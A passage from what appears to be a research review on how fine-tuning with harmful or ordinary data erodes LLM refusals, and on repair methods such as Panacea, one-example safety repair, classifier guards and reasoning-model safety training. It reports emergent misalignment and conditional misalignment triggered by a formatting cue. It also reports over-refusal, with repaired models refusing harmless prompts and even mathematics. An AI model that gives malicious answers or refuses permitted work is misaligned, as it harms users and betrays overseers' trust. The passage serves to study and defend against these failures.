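Vaccine doesn't reliably help with harmful data either. When 20% of the data was harmful, Nguyen and colleagues found that Vaccine left the harmful score almost unchanged on mathematics (23.9% without it, 23.6% with it) and made it 5 to 16 points worse on the other three tasks. They may have undertrained the model, because perturbed training converges more slowly and they ran the safety training for 20 epochs instead of the original 50, at half the learning rate. But Liu and colleagues got good results with 20 epochs at the original learning rate. In the newest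 test, *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Vaccine model on 500 harmful examples, after which it refused three of ten prompts, down from all ten. They had no undefended model for comparison.

### Perturbing the weights after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues found that Vaccine slowed the rise in harmful answers without stopping it, so they looked for a change to make after fine-tuning. They first added random noise to the weights of a fine-tuned model. Harmful scores fell, but accuracy in mathematics also fell, to 0.7% with the strongest noise. A model this badly damaged probably can't write useful instructions for a crime either, so the low harmful score doesn't mean that it started refusing again.

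Kim and colleagues had found the opposite, that noise destroys safety. Part of the disagreement may come from scoring. Kim and colleagues counted any response without a refusal phrase as unsafe, including gibberish, which the classifier that Wang and colleagues used would probably label harmless.

Their method, Panacea, replaces the noise with a chosen direction. Let $g(w)$ be the loss on the user's data and $h(w)$ the loss on a separate set of harmful answers. Training solves

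$$\max_{w}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;\lambda\big(h(w+\epsilon)-h(w)\big)-g(w)$$

The best perturbation is again a scaled gradient, $\epsilon^* = \rho\,\nabla h(w)/\|\nabla h(w)\|$, but this time it shifts the weights to make harmful answers less likely. Fine-tuning trains the weights both to perform the user's task and to make such a shift work well. After fine-tuning, the developer permanently adds the last $\epsilon$ to the weights, so Panacea is partly prevention and partly repair.

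Wang and colleagues tested the final shift separately by comparing each model before and after it. The fine-tuning data were GSM8K problems with 10% harmful examples.

| Model | Harmful score before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.3% → 20.1% | 16.0% → 16.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | 39.6% → 10.7% | 52.0% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 14.1% → 5.2% | 65.7% → 65.4% |

A single shift of the weights removed more than half of the harmful answers and left math accuracy intact. Larger shifts eventually reduced accuracy too. For Llama, doubling the shift lowered the harmful score to 8.3% and accuracy to 15.1%, and a shift five times as large lowered them to 2.1% and 6.3%. This is what one would expect if the model started well inside the Pareto frontier and then reached it.

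The repair was less complete on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The harmful score was 35.7% with Panacea, compared with 47.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy was 2.8 points lower.

Panacea shows that harmful behaviour and mathematical skill can be separated after a model has learned both from the same dataset. But the harmful behaviour came mostly from the harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean GSM8K data gave a harmful score of only 5.2%, so the mathematics itself left little damage to repair. Panacea lowered that score to 1.8%, and lowered accuracy from 16.4% to 15.0%.

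## Repairing a fine-tuned model with one or a few examples

Panacea only works if the developer uses it during fine-tuning. A simpler repair is to train the finished model a little more on refusals alone, as Guo and colleagues did with 10 to 50 safety examples. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues report that a single example is enough.

### Choosing the example

They collected 256 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write a refusal to each. They then searched this set with an optimisation on two levels. A list $w$ of zeros and ones marks the selected examples. On the lower level, the fine-tuned model $\theta^*$ trains on the selected examples and becomes $\theta(w)$. On the upper level, the search looks for the $w$ that minimises

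$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{harm}}} D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}\|\,\pi_{\theta(w)}\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{task}}} D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\,\pi_{\theta(w)}\big) + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

where $\pi$ stands for a model's answer probabilities and $\theta_0$ is the original aligned model. The first term is small when the repaired model answers harmful prompts as the original did. The second is small when it answers task prompts as the fine-tuned model did. The last term is constant if the number of selected examples is fixed, so it matters only when the search allows fractional values of $w$.

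The best-performing example pairs a request to bypass system security checks with a two-sentence refusal. Repairing the model takes ten epochs of training on this example, or ten updates, since each epoch has only one example.

The search needs much more than one example. It requires the original model, a set of harmful prompts, the user's task data, and an estimate of how the model would behave after training on different selections. Someone who has only the fine-tuned model couldn't run it. But Zhang and colleagues used the same example for all their main repairs, so a developer might be able to run the search once and reuse the result.

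### Results on four models

They fine-tuned three open models on several tasks, sometimes adding 100 harmful examples. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) with a classifier that labels each answer as harmful or not. Each cell in the table gives the result before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and after repair. Skill is measured by accuracy on GSM8K and by ROUGE-1 on the summaries.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | ASR | Skill |
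|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K and harmful examples | 1.5% → 93.6% → 0% | 76.7 → 84.7 → 84.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogue summaries | 1.5% → 30.9% → 0% | 42.5 → 71.3 → 71.3 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K and harmful examples | 23.6% → 97.0% → 17.3% | 28.5 → 51.2 → 51.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Dialogue summaries | 23.6% → 45.2% → 18.5% | 39.5 → 62.4 → 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K and harmful examples | 12.1% → 96.4% → 10.0% | 70.6 → 80.3 → 80.2 |
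| Qwen2.5-7B | Dialogue summaries | 12.1% → 33.9% → 10.3% | 51.2 → 73.9 → 73.6 |

After repair, Mistral and Qwen still answered a fair number of harmful requests, but both were slightly safer than they had been before fine-tuning. Raising the number of harmful examples to 1,000 made almost no difference to the repaired models.

The dialogue-summary rows are the most useful for understanding why safety was lost. In the GSM8K rows, nearly all the damage came from the harmful examples. Llama's ASR after training on clean GSM8K data was only 7.6%. The summaries contained nothing harmful, but training on them did real damage to safety while teaching the models a large new skill. The repair undid that damage and lowered task performance by at most 0.3 points. At least here, restoring refusals did not require removing the skill or most of the training that produced it.

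OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so the repair of GPT-4.1 used ten. The model had been fine-tuned on database queries, and the repair lowered its attack success rate from 12.4% to 0% and its task score from 100.0 to 99.8. But GPT-4.1 had scored 97.5 on the task before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had added little skill that the repair could remove.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to block the repair by adding the chosen request, paired with a harmful answer, to the harmful training data. The repair still reduced Llama's attack success rate from 95.8% to 0%.

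The repaired model may have learned a new way of refusing rather than recovered the old one. The original Llama's response to a question about making a pipe bomb included an explanation that such devices are illegal and dangerous. The repaired model's response was a one-sentence apology followed by "Please follow safety guidelines", which closely copies the repair example. This is only one answer, but it fits the third view, on which a model that still recognises harm only needs to learn what response to give.

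### Comparison with other methods

Zhang and colleagues compared their repair with seven other methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on database queries. Most of the seven act before or during fine-tuning. BackdoorAlign trains on safety examples with a hidden trigger, Lisa brings safety data into fine-tuning, and STAR-DSS adjusts training token by token according to a safety signal. ConstrainedSFT is the restriction on opening tokens by Qi, Panda and colleagues. Antidote removes weights it identifies as harmful, and DirectionAlign resets some weights to their original values.

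| Method | ASR | Task score | MMLU | Extra GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 14.9 | 45.8 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4% | 99.4 | 45.8 | – |
| Vaccine | 14.6% | 99.4 | 45.1 | 1.09 |
| Lisa | 12.0% | 94.3 | 44.6 | 0.20 |
| Antidote | 10.8% | 92.5 | 44.1 | 0.04 |
| BackdoorAlign | 6.9% | 91.5 | 43.2 | 0.21 |
| ConstrainedSFT | 3.3% | 98.5 | 45.3 | 0.25 |
| DirectionAlign | 2.1% | 96.8 | 44.9 | 1.33 |
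| STAR-DSS | 0% | 99.0 | 45.7 | 2.45 |
| One example | 0% | 99.4 | 45.8 | 0.02 |

The three methods with the lowest task scores each gained some safety but lost five to eight points on the task. The last row shows that this loss was avoidable, so the table is not good evidence of a trade-off between safety and skill. The repair time of 0.02 hours, a little over a minute, almost certainly doesn't include the search for the example.

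### The wrong example, or too many

How well a single example repairs the model depends on which example is used. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate (ASR) to 95.2%, then tried repairing it with one refusal at a time, each from a different category. A refusal about illegal activity lowered ASR to 0.6%, but one about malware lowered it only to 16.4% and one about financial advice to 15.2%. Three refusals of vague, general requests brought ASR to 0.3% or less.

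Vague examples from other sources also worked. The best one in a public Anthropic dataset pairs "Tell me something bad" with a reply that the assistant doesn't understand the question. It reduced ASR to 0% in two Llama models, though the reply isn't really a refusal. The harmfulness classifier would presumably score a model as fully safe if it answered every dangerous request by saying it didn't understand.

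Using more safety examples helped little and noticeably lowered the score on database queries. There may be a trade-off between skill and safety, or the score may have dropped only because the repair data had no task examples, as in the two-weight example. Adding task examples to the repair data would test this.

Over-refusal is the largest gap in the evidence. Zhang and colleagues report no results on XSTest, OR-Bench or any similar test, and the benchmarks they do use contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous. They mention over-refusal once, in an appendix experiment that adds a computed safety correction to the weights and varies its strength. The attack success rate (ASR) dropped sharply once the strength exceeded 0.8, but above 1.2 the model refused so many harmless requests that its task score collapsed. The strength that restores safety is therefore quite close to the strength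 that ruins task performance. All three open models also ended with a lower ASR than they had originally, as they would if the repair had made them somewhat too ready to refuse.

### Whether safety gradients are special

To explain why one example is enough, Zhang and colleagues argue that safety lies in very few directions. They take the gradient of the loss on a safety example, which for each weight matrix is itself a matrix, and split it into separate directions with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ that measure their strength. The share of the gradient's squared size in the strongest $k$ directions is

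$$\mathrm{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2}$$

For $k = 20$ out of thousands of possible directions, this share was 86% in Llama 2, 92% in Llama 3.1, 94% in Mistral and 95% in Qwen.

But the gradient of any short example has few directions. For a layer that multiplies its inputs $x_t$ by a weight matrix, the gradient is

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t x_t^\top$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\delta_t$ is the error signal at token $t$. Each term contributes one direction, so a text of $T$ tokens can't produce more than $T$. The chosen request and refusal come to roughly 20 tokens, plus formatting. A recipe of the same length would also have most of its gradient in about 20 directions, and the paper gives no figures for harmless examples.

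The second piece of evidence is that one example pushes the weights in much the same directions as the whole set of 256. Zhang and colleagues found overlaps between 0.75 and 0.94 for three general refusals, using the same kind of 0-to-1 score as Ponkshe and colleagues. The strength of this result depends on how many directions they kept. For random directions, the expected score is the larger of the two numbers of directions divided by the width of the layer. If they kept 20 directions from each gradient in a layer 4,096 wide, the expected score is 0.005, and 0.85 is a very strong result. If they kept 3,000 from the gradient of the full set, the expected score is 0.73. The score also doesn't measure whether two gradients point the same way or opposite ways along a shared direction.

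A more direct experiment shows that a simple change can restore refusals. Changing the weights only along the 20 strongest directions of the safety gradient was enough to bring the attack success rate (ASR) back to its level before fine-tuning. But this doesn't show what caused the damage, because it would be just as true if the skill learned in fine-tuning had caused it.

### The convergence theorem

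The repair took no more than ten epochs for Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and after 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why model size made no difference. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ be the loss on the safety data and $\mathcal{L}^*$ its lowest possible value. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Near each point that training passes through, a matrix $H$ limits the curvature of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue is at most $\ell$, and its effective rank, the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest, is at most $r$.
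- The slope is never small unless the loss is close to its lowest value. Formally, $\tfrac12\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2 \ge \mu(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*)$ for some $\mu > 0$.

If the step size $\eta$ is at most $1/(\ell r)$, then each update satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1})-\mathcal{L}^* \le (1-\mu\eta)\,\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)-\mathcal{L}^*\big)$$

The number of updates needed to bring the excess loss below $\varepsilon$ is therefore of order

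$$r\,\frac{\ell}{\mu}\,\log\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*}{\varepsilon}$$

which doesn't contain the number of parameters.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't need the low-rank assumption. The proof bounds $g^\top H g$, where $g$ is the gradient, using the sum of the eigenvalues of $H$, which gives $\ell r\|g\|^2$. Using only the largest eigenvalue gives the tighter bound $\ell\|g\|^2$. This removes the factor $r$ and leaves the textbook result for gradient descent, which doesn't depend on the number of parameters either. If $r$ is 20, the theorem's upper bound on the number of updates is twenty times the textbook one.

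The constants $\ell$ and $\mu$ could also change with the size of the model. The theorem only concerns the loss on the safety data, so it doesn't explain the more surprising result that learning to refuse one request makes a model refuse others.

### Independent tests of the repair

Two other groups have since tried the method as a baseline, with much less success. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two models on harmful datasets of different sizes and on GSM8K mixed with harmful examples. They then repaired each model with the same kind of safety message, which took about 15 seconds. The table gives the share of safe answers to harmful requests before and after repair.

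| Model | 100 harmful examples | 500 harmful examples | 1,000 harmful examples | GSM8K and harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% → 100% | 10% → 67% | 11% → 13% | 12% → 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3% → 36% | 5% → 53% | 2% → 2% | 1% → 40% |

The three harmful datasets also differed in content, so the result may not be due to their size. The repair usually preserved task scores, but it cut accuracy from 81% to 19% in a Llama model fine-tuned on clean database queries.

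Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, found the reverse problem, with the one-example repair improving safety but lowering task accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B with LoRA on 12 harmless datasets, and the repair made nearly all of the fine-tuned models much safer. On one set of harmful prompts, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 22.4% to 0.7% for Llama and from 19.2% to 4.9% for Qwen. Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 54.0% for Llama and from 73.0% to 66.6% for Qwen.

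The losses were very uneven. Llama kept all its accuracy on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, but dropped from 86.6% to 18.8% on ARC's multiple-choice science questions. Most of those have four options, so guessing would have scored about 25%. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers, perhaps because it was refusing the questions. Qwen scored 91.5% on the same questions after repair, slightly more than before. Ten updates at a fixed strength probably change some models too much and others too little, which would also explain the failures that Li and colleagues saw. This is more likely than school science conflicting with safety in only one of the two models.

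The successful repairs still show that one or a few examples can be enough to restore safety. These tests show that whether so few are enough depends on the setting, and that a developer who wants to rely on the method has to check each repaired model.

Li and colleagues got better results by preparing the repair in advance. They alternate between two steps. The first damages the original model a little with harmful and ordinary training data. The second trains a separate LoRA patch that makes the damaged model refuse harmful requests and still answer ordinary ones. After about 21 minutes of this, they add the same patch to every model that a customer fine-tunes. At least 94% of answers were then safe in all 12 tests, and task scores stayed within 1.7 points. The patch had to be trained on many stages of damage, because one trained only on the undamaged model left 16% of answers safe.

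A fixed patch is the same for every customer, so it can't reverse the particular changes that one customer's data made to the weights. It presumably overrides the damage by making refusal strong enough to occur despite those changes. The patch's success is good evidence that refusal is easy to switch on independently of most skills, but it tells us rather little about what switched refusal off. Strengthening refusal this way also raises the question of over-refusal again, which Li and colleagues leave to future work.

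### Repairing more than refusals

If repair with one or a few examples worked only on refusals, the third view could explain it completely. In 2025, however, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, differs from a loss of refusals because the questions are harmless.

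Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that emergent misalignment is also easy to reverse. They started from a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 updates with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned, and neither repair required examples of refusals.

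Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers suggest that bad training data amplify a "toxic persona" the model had already learned from ordinary text, because such a character would plausibly give bad answers. A little good data can then weaken it again. This extends the third view from refusals to a much wider range of behaviour.

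The repair with health advice is the closer parallel to restoring safety while keeping a skill. The model repaired that way was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so it had kept more of the narrow habit while losing nearly all of the broad malice, and the two were evidently separable. But writing insecure code isn't a useful skill, so the result is weak evidence on whether useful skills conflict with good behaviour.

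The repair was also less complete than the main score indicates. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours took far more than 35 updates to fade, and a few hadn't returned to normal after 180. After training on health advice, the toxic-persona feature was weaker but still above its original level. Wang and colleagues limit the claim to this type of misalignment.

Later work gives more reason for caution. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model then looked aligned on the standard questions. But when they told it to format its answers as a Python string, as in its original training, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, which is still low but about ten times the rate without the instruction.

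Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question the speed of the repair. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, and misalignment dropped steeply within 40 examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. OpenAI's result used different data and may not have this flaw, but a change in style could evidently look like a change in values in tests like these.

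### Safety from a separate classifier

A developer can also make a fine-tuned model safe without changing its weights, as Aliev and colleagues propose in place of the one-example repair. Their system attaches a small side network, with 3% to 4% as many parameters as the model, that reads the model's internal states and scores each prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The system refuses prompts that score 0.5 or more, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest as usual.

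A second network learns to generate side networks, so that a new one doesn't have to be trained for every model. It runs about 50 harmless calibration prompts through the fine-tuned model, averages the internal states at each layer, and produces the side network's weights from those averages in one pass.

For Llama-3-8B, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 22.4% to 0.1%, and task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5%. Most of the loss in accuracy came from two datasets, news classification and general instructions, where it fell by about 3.5 points. This was probably because the classifier blocked some harmless prompts.

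This may well be the most practical method for someone running a service, but it provides almost no evidence about the cause of safety loss. The fine-tuned model is as unsafe as before, and the classifier keeps the prompts it would answer badly from reaching it. That would work equally well whether fine-tuning had weakened refusals by accident or the new skill were impossible to combine with refusing in a single set of weights.

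The side network's success doesn't confirm that fine-tuned models still recognise harm, even though the network reads the model's own states. It has 12 layers, and the system learned from about 7,000 harmful prompts. The network could therefore detect a dangerous prompt from little more than its words, which any fine-tuned model has to represent in order to answer.

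## The price of restoring safety in reasoning models

Most repairs described so far protected fairly small skills, such as summarising dialogues or solving school mathematics. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, are a harder case. Training a model to reason this way can add 20 points or more to its scores on difficult tests. It also changes the start of every answer, where refusals seem most fragile. If repair is easy only when the new skill is small, it should be difficult here.

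### Safety training after reasoning training

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the group that developed Vaccine, was an early measurement of how much reasoning ability models lose through safety training, and it found a large loss. The study followed the order DeepSeek used to build R1, with reasoning training first and safety training second. It started from three finished reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each: s1.1, LIMO and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights of each model for five epochs on 1,000 safety examples.

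They tried two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they made, the chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal follows. In SafeChain, another DeepSeek model reasons for several paragraphs about why the request is a problem before it refuses. The table gives the results for s1.1. AIME has 30 competition problems, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems. The harmful score comes from 1,000 test questions.

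| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight GPUs and almost eliminated harmful answers, but average accuracy fell by 31 points. SafeChain halved the harmful score and lowered accuracy by seven points. Huang and colleagues concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety. They limited this conclusion to the order of training they used, and they did not try reinforcement learning for the safety stage.

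The paper's results give some reason to doubt that the loss was unavoidable. After DirectRefusal, s1.1 scored eight points below the Qwen chat model, which had never had the reasoning training. A conflict between refusing and long reasoning might explain why s1.1 lost the 23 points it had gained, but not why it lost eight more. With LIMO, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy from 49.5% to 41.4% without making the model safer, as the harmful score rose slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%.

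After training on SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost one point on GPQA, or two questions out of 198, and its harmful score fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A close relative of that model had written the SafeChain answers. Huang and colleagues therefore guessed that safety data might do less damage when they resemble what the model would write itself.

### Rewriting refusals in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this guess in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had the model rewrite the reasoning and the answer from each safety example in its own words. They kept the original passage if the rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or if the model commented on the task instead of doing it. They then fine-tuned as before.

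The table shows results for s1.1-7B, a smaller model related to the one above. Reasoning is the average accuracy on four tests, and safety is the average share of safe answers to three sets of harmful requests. STAR-1 and R1-ACT are safety datasets whose examples include reasoning about the request before the answer.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original wording | Safety, rewritten |
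|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | 38.3% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the datasets recovered about three-quarters of the reasoning loss from DirectRefusal, more than half from R1-ACT and a fifth from STAR-1. On s1.1-32B, the original DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning score from 68.4% to 47.0%, while the rewritten version lowered it to 60.1%.

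R1-ACT did nearly as much damage as DirectRefusal although its examples contain explicit reasoning, so short chains of thought can't be the whole explanation. Over-refusal may be a large part of it. After DirectRefusal, the model refused about half of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 81.4% to 10.2%. Xie and colleagues found that its answers to the MATH500 problems shared little wording with its earlier answers, which they attribute to repeated safety phrases such as "I should not answer this question". If that is right, the model was refusing to do mathematics and may still have known how to solve the problems.

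The token limit also makes the scores hard to interpret. The tests allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together. On one broad test, s1.1-7B scored 28.7%, half the Qwen chat model's score, probably because it often ran out of tokens. Safety training that changes the length of a model's reasoning could therefore raise or lower its scores without changing what it can do.

Xie and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten examples in a set of 600. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten. This is good evidence that the wording matters. But a rewritten version of a six-word thought is presumably longer and more varied, as well as more familiar to the model, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

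The best result came from QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in compressed form. With rewritten DirectRefusal examples, s1.1-7B gave safe answers 98.7% of the time, and its reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly higher than before the repair, so there was no safety tax on these tests. Oddly, QLoRA with the original wording did not change safety, so something may have gone wrong in that run. The comparison between the rewritten examples and the starting model doesn't use that run.

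### Short answers and unfamiliar answers

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) have the model write its own safety examples. They tell it that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, keep the answers that a safety classifier accepts, and then train the model to give those answers without the instruction. They also train it on its ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

They also show how much any such training has to change a model. Let $p$ be the model's current distribution of answers to a prompt, $\alpha$ the share of those answers that the classifier accepts, and $p^+$ the distribution of the accepted answers alone. If $r$ is any distribution of acceptable answers that the model could learn, then

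$$D_{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log\alpha + D_{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

The first term is the minimum change required, whatever data the model learns from. If the model answers a harmful prompt safely 30% of the time, that minimum is 1.2 nats. The second term is zero if the model learns from its own safe answers and positive if it learns from another source's. For a mathematics problem, the classifier accepts nearly every answer, so $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the model hardly needs to change.

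This makes Huang and colleagues' guess precise, but it doesn't prove it. The formula treats each prompt separately, whereas reasoning gets worse when training on harmful prompts changes the model's answers to other prompts. The refusal instruction also shifts the model's answers somewhat away from $p^+$.

Two experiments by Lee and colleagues help to separate the effect of short answers from that of unfamiliar ones. When they removed the reasoning from refusals that the model had written itself, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.1% for an 8-billion-parameter R1 model and from 44.0% to 42.0% for Qwen3-0.6B. So refusing without reasoning lowers accuracy somewhat even when the wording is the model's own.

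Unfamiliar answers did much more damage in the other experiment. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points after training on safety data from an R1 model of similar size. But that R1 model also reasoned worse, averaging 53.8% accuracy against Qwen's 64.9%. Qwen may have learned to imitate its poorer reasoning, in which case the loss had little to do with safety or familiarity.

Training on unfamiliar data can also leave accuracy intact. Qwen3-1.7B found STAR-1's examples much harder to predict than examples it had generated itself, with a perplexity of 7.35 against 1.55. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Training on STAR-1 barely changed the model's accuracy, which was 64.9% before and 65.0% after.

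Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which may explain why their models lost so little reasoning accuracy. Even when trained on DirectRefusal, Qwen3-4B lost only 0.2 points and Qwen3-8B gained two, although both models then refused about a third of the harmless XSTest prompts. The 31-point loss in *Safety Tax* therefore seems to come from changing every weight to fit unsuitable examples. When Qwen3-4B was trained on examples it had written itself, it gave harmful answers 9.6% of the time on one benchmark, down from 38.2%. Its reasoning accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.2%, and it refused only 2.8% of the XSTest prompts.

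### Correcting the model's own attempts

Full fine-tuning still has a price when the model writes its own examples. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, blame the fact that the examples stay fixed while the model changes. In their method the model in training, $p_S$, writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $q$. A frozen copy, $p_T$, reads the same prompt with an added instruction $c$ to refuse or to help, as appropriate. Training then reduces the difference between their predictions at each token of the answer:

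$$\sum_t D_{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid c, q, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\big)$$

The model learns almost nothing where the two copies already agree. Fu and colleagues found that, on harmful prompts, the copies disagreed most in the first ten tokens, as the third view predicts. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that about 80% of the training signal in this kind of method comes from about 8% of the tokens, and that irrelevant changes of style in the rest distort general ability. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) also focuses on the opening, training the model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts to reason.

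Fu and colleagues tested five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Average reasoning accuracy was 68.3% at the start, 64.8% after full fine-tuning on fixed self-written examples, and 67.9% with their method. Their method also cut the average rate of harmful answers from 54% to 12%.

Better coding scores hide part of the remaining loss. On mathematics and science alone, Qwen3-0.6B lost 5.8 points, Qwen3-1.7B lost 2.6 and Qwen3-8B lost 1.1. The smaller loss in larger models is encouraging, but those models also needed less repair. At the start, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers 27% of the time, compared with 66% for Qwen3-0.6B.

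### Removing the conflict from each update

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use reinforcement learning for the safety stage, which *Safety Tax* had left untested. After a brief warm-up on 100 examples, the model answers harmful prompts and GPT-4o scores each response in four ways:

- whether the reasoning assesses the danger
- whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content
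- whether they agree with each other
- whether the answer offers something useful

The model also practises mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems in the same updates.

To protect reasoning, Sun and colleagues use A-GEM's correction with the roles reversed. Where the gradient of the safety loss, $g_s$, conflicts with that of the reasoning loss, $g_r$, they remove the conflicting part and train on the remainder, $\tilde g_s$. For example, if $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-0.6, 0.8)$, the corrected safety gradient is $(0, 0.8)$, which no longer conflicts with $g_r$ and has 64% of the original's squared length.

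A small enough safety step can then do no harm to reasoning. Real steps have some length, and Sun and colleagues show that the total loss in reasoning is at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\sum_t \eta_t^2\,\|\tilde g_s^t + \beta_1 g_r^t\|^2$$

where $L$ limits the curvature of the reasoning loss, $\eta_t$ is the step size and $\beta_1$ is the weight on reasoning. If the gradients stay about the same size, twice as many steps of half the length would halve this limit. But the proof assumes exact gradients, whereas training estimates them from small batches.

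The method also discards the reasoning problems whose gradients conflict most with safety. This lets the model learn safety faster, but skills that conflict with safety get the least protection.

The table gives results for three R1 models. Safety is the share of safe responses to disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, and general ability is the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

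| Model size | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.0% → 98.0% | 45.9% → 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% → 98.4% | 65.5% → 64.8% |
| 14 billion | 56.0% → 100% | 73.4% → 73.8% |

Sun and colleagues say that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax. The averages support this, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of recent programming problems fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, a loss of ten problems out of 166. It is also uncertain how much the gradient correction contributes. Without it, the same model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% on MATH500 and solved two fewer programming problems.

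Because the model practises reasoning throughout, its scores could hold steady even if safety training weakened its reasoning. A fairer comparison would be with a model that had the same practice but no safety training. Sun and colleagues use this comparison to define the tax of a single update, but they compare the finished models with the starting ones.

Part of the tradeoff may also have shifted to over-refusal. The 7-billion-parameter model's safety scores match those of a version that refused 47.7% of harmless prompts in a separate test, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. Extra training on harmless prompts lowered the refusal rate to 22.3% but also slightly reduced safety.

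### From small reasoning models to large gains in capability

SAVeR² also provides the main evidence from a very large model. Sun and colleagues applied it to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, using 15,000 prompts and 1,024 processors. Safe final answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the chain of thought handled the risk correctly in 73.0% of cases, up from 38.0%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

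So there is no sign that the loss in capability grows steeply with model size. But R1's final answers were already mostly safe, and MMLU mainly tests knowledge, so a loss in long reasoning could go unnoticed. A small loss would be consistent with *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, which found in mid-2025 that the remedies tried by then reduced the loss but did not quite eliminate it.

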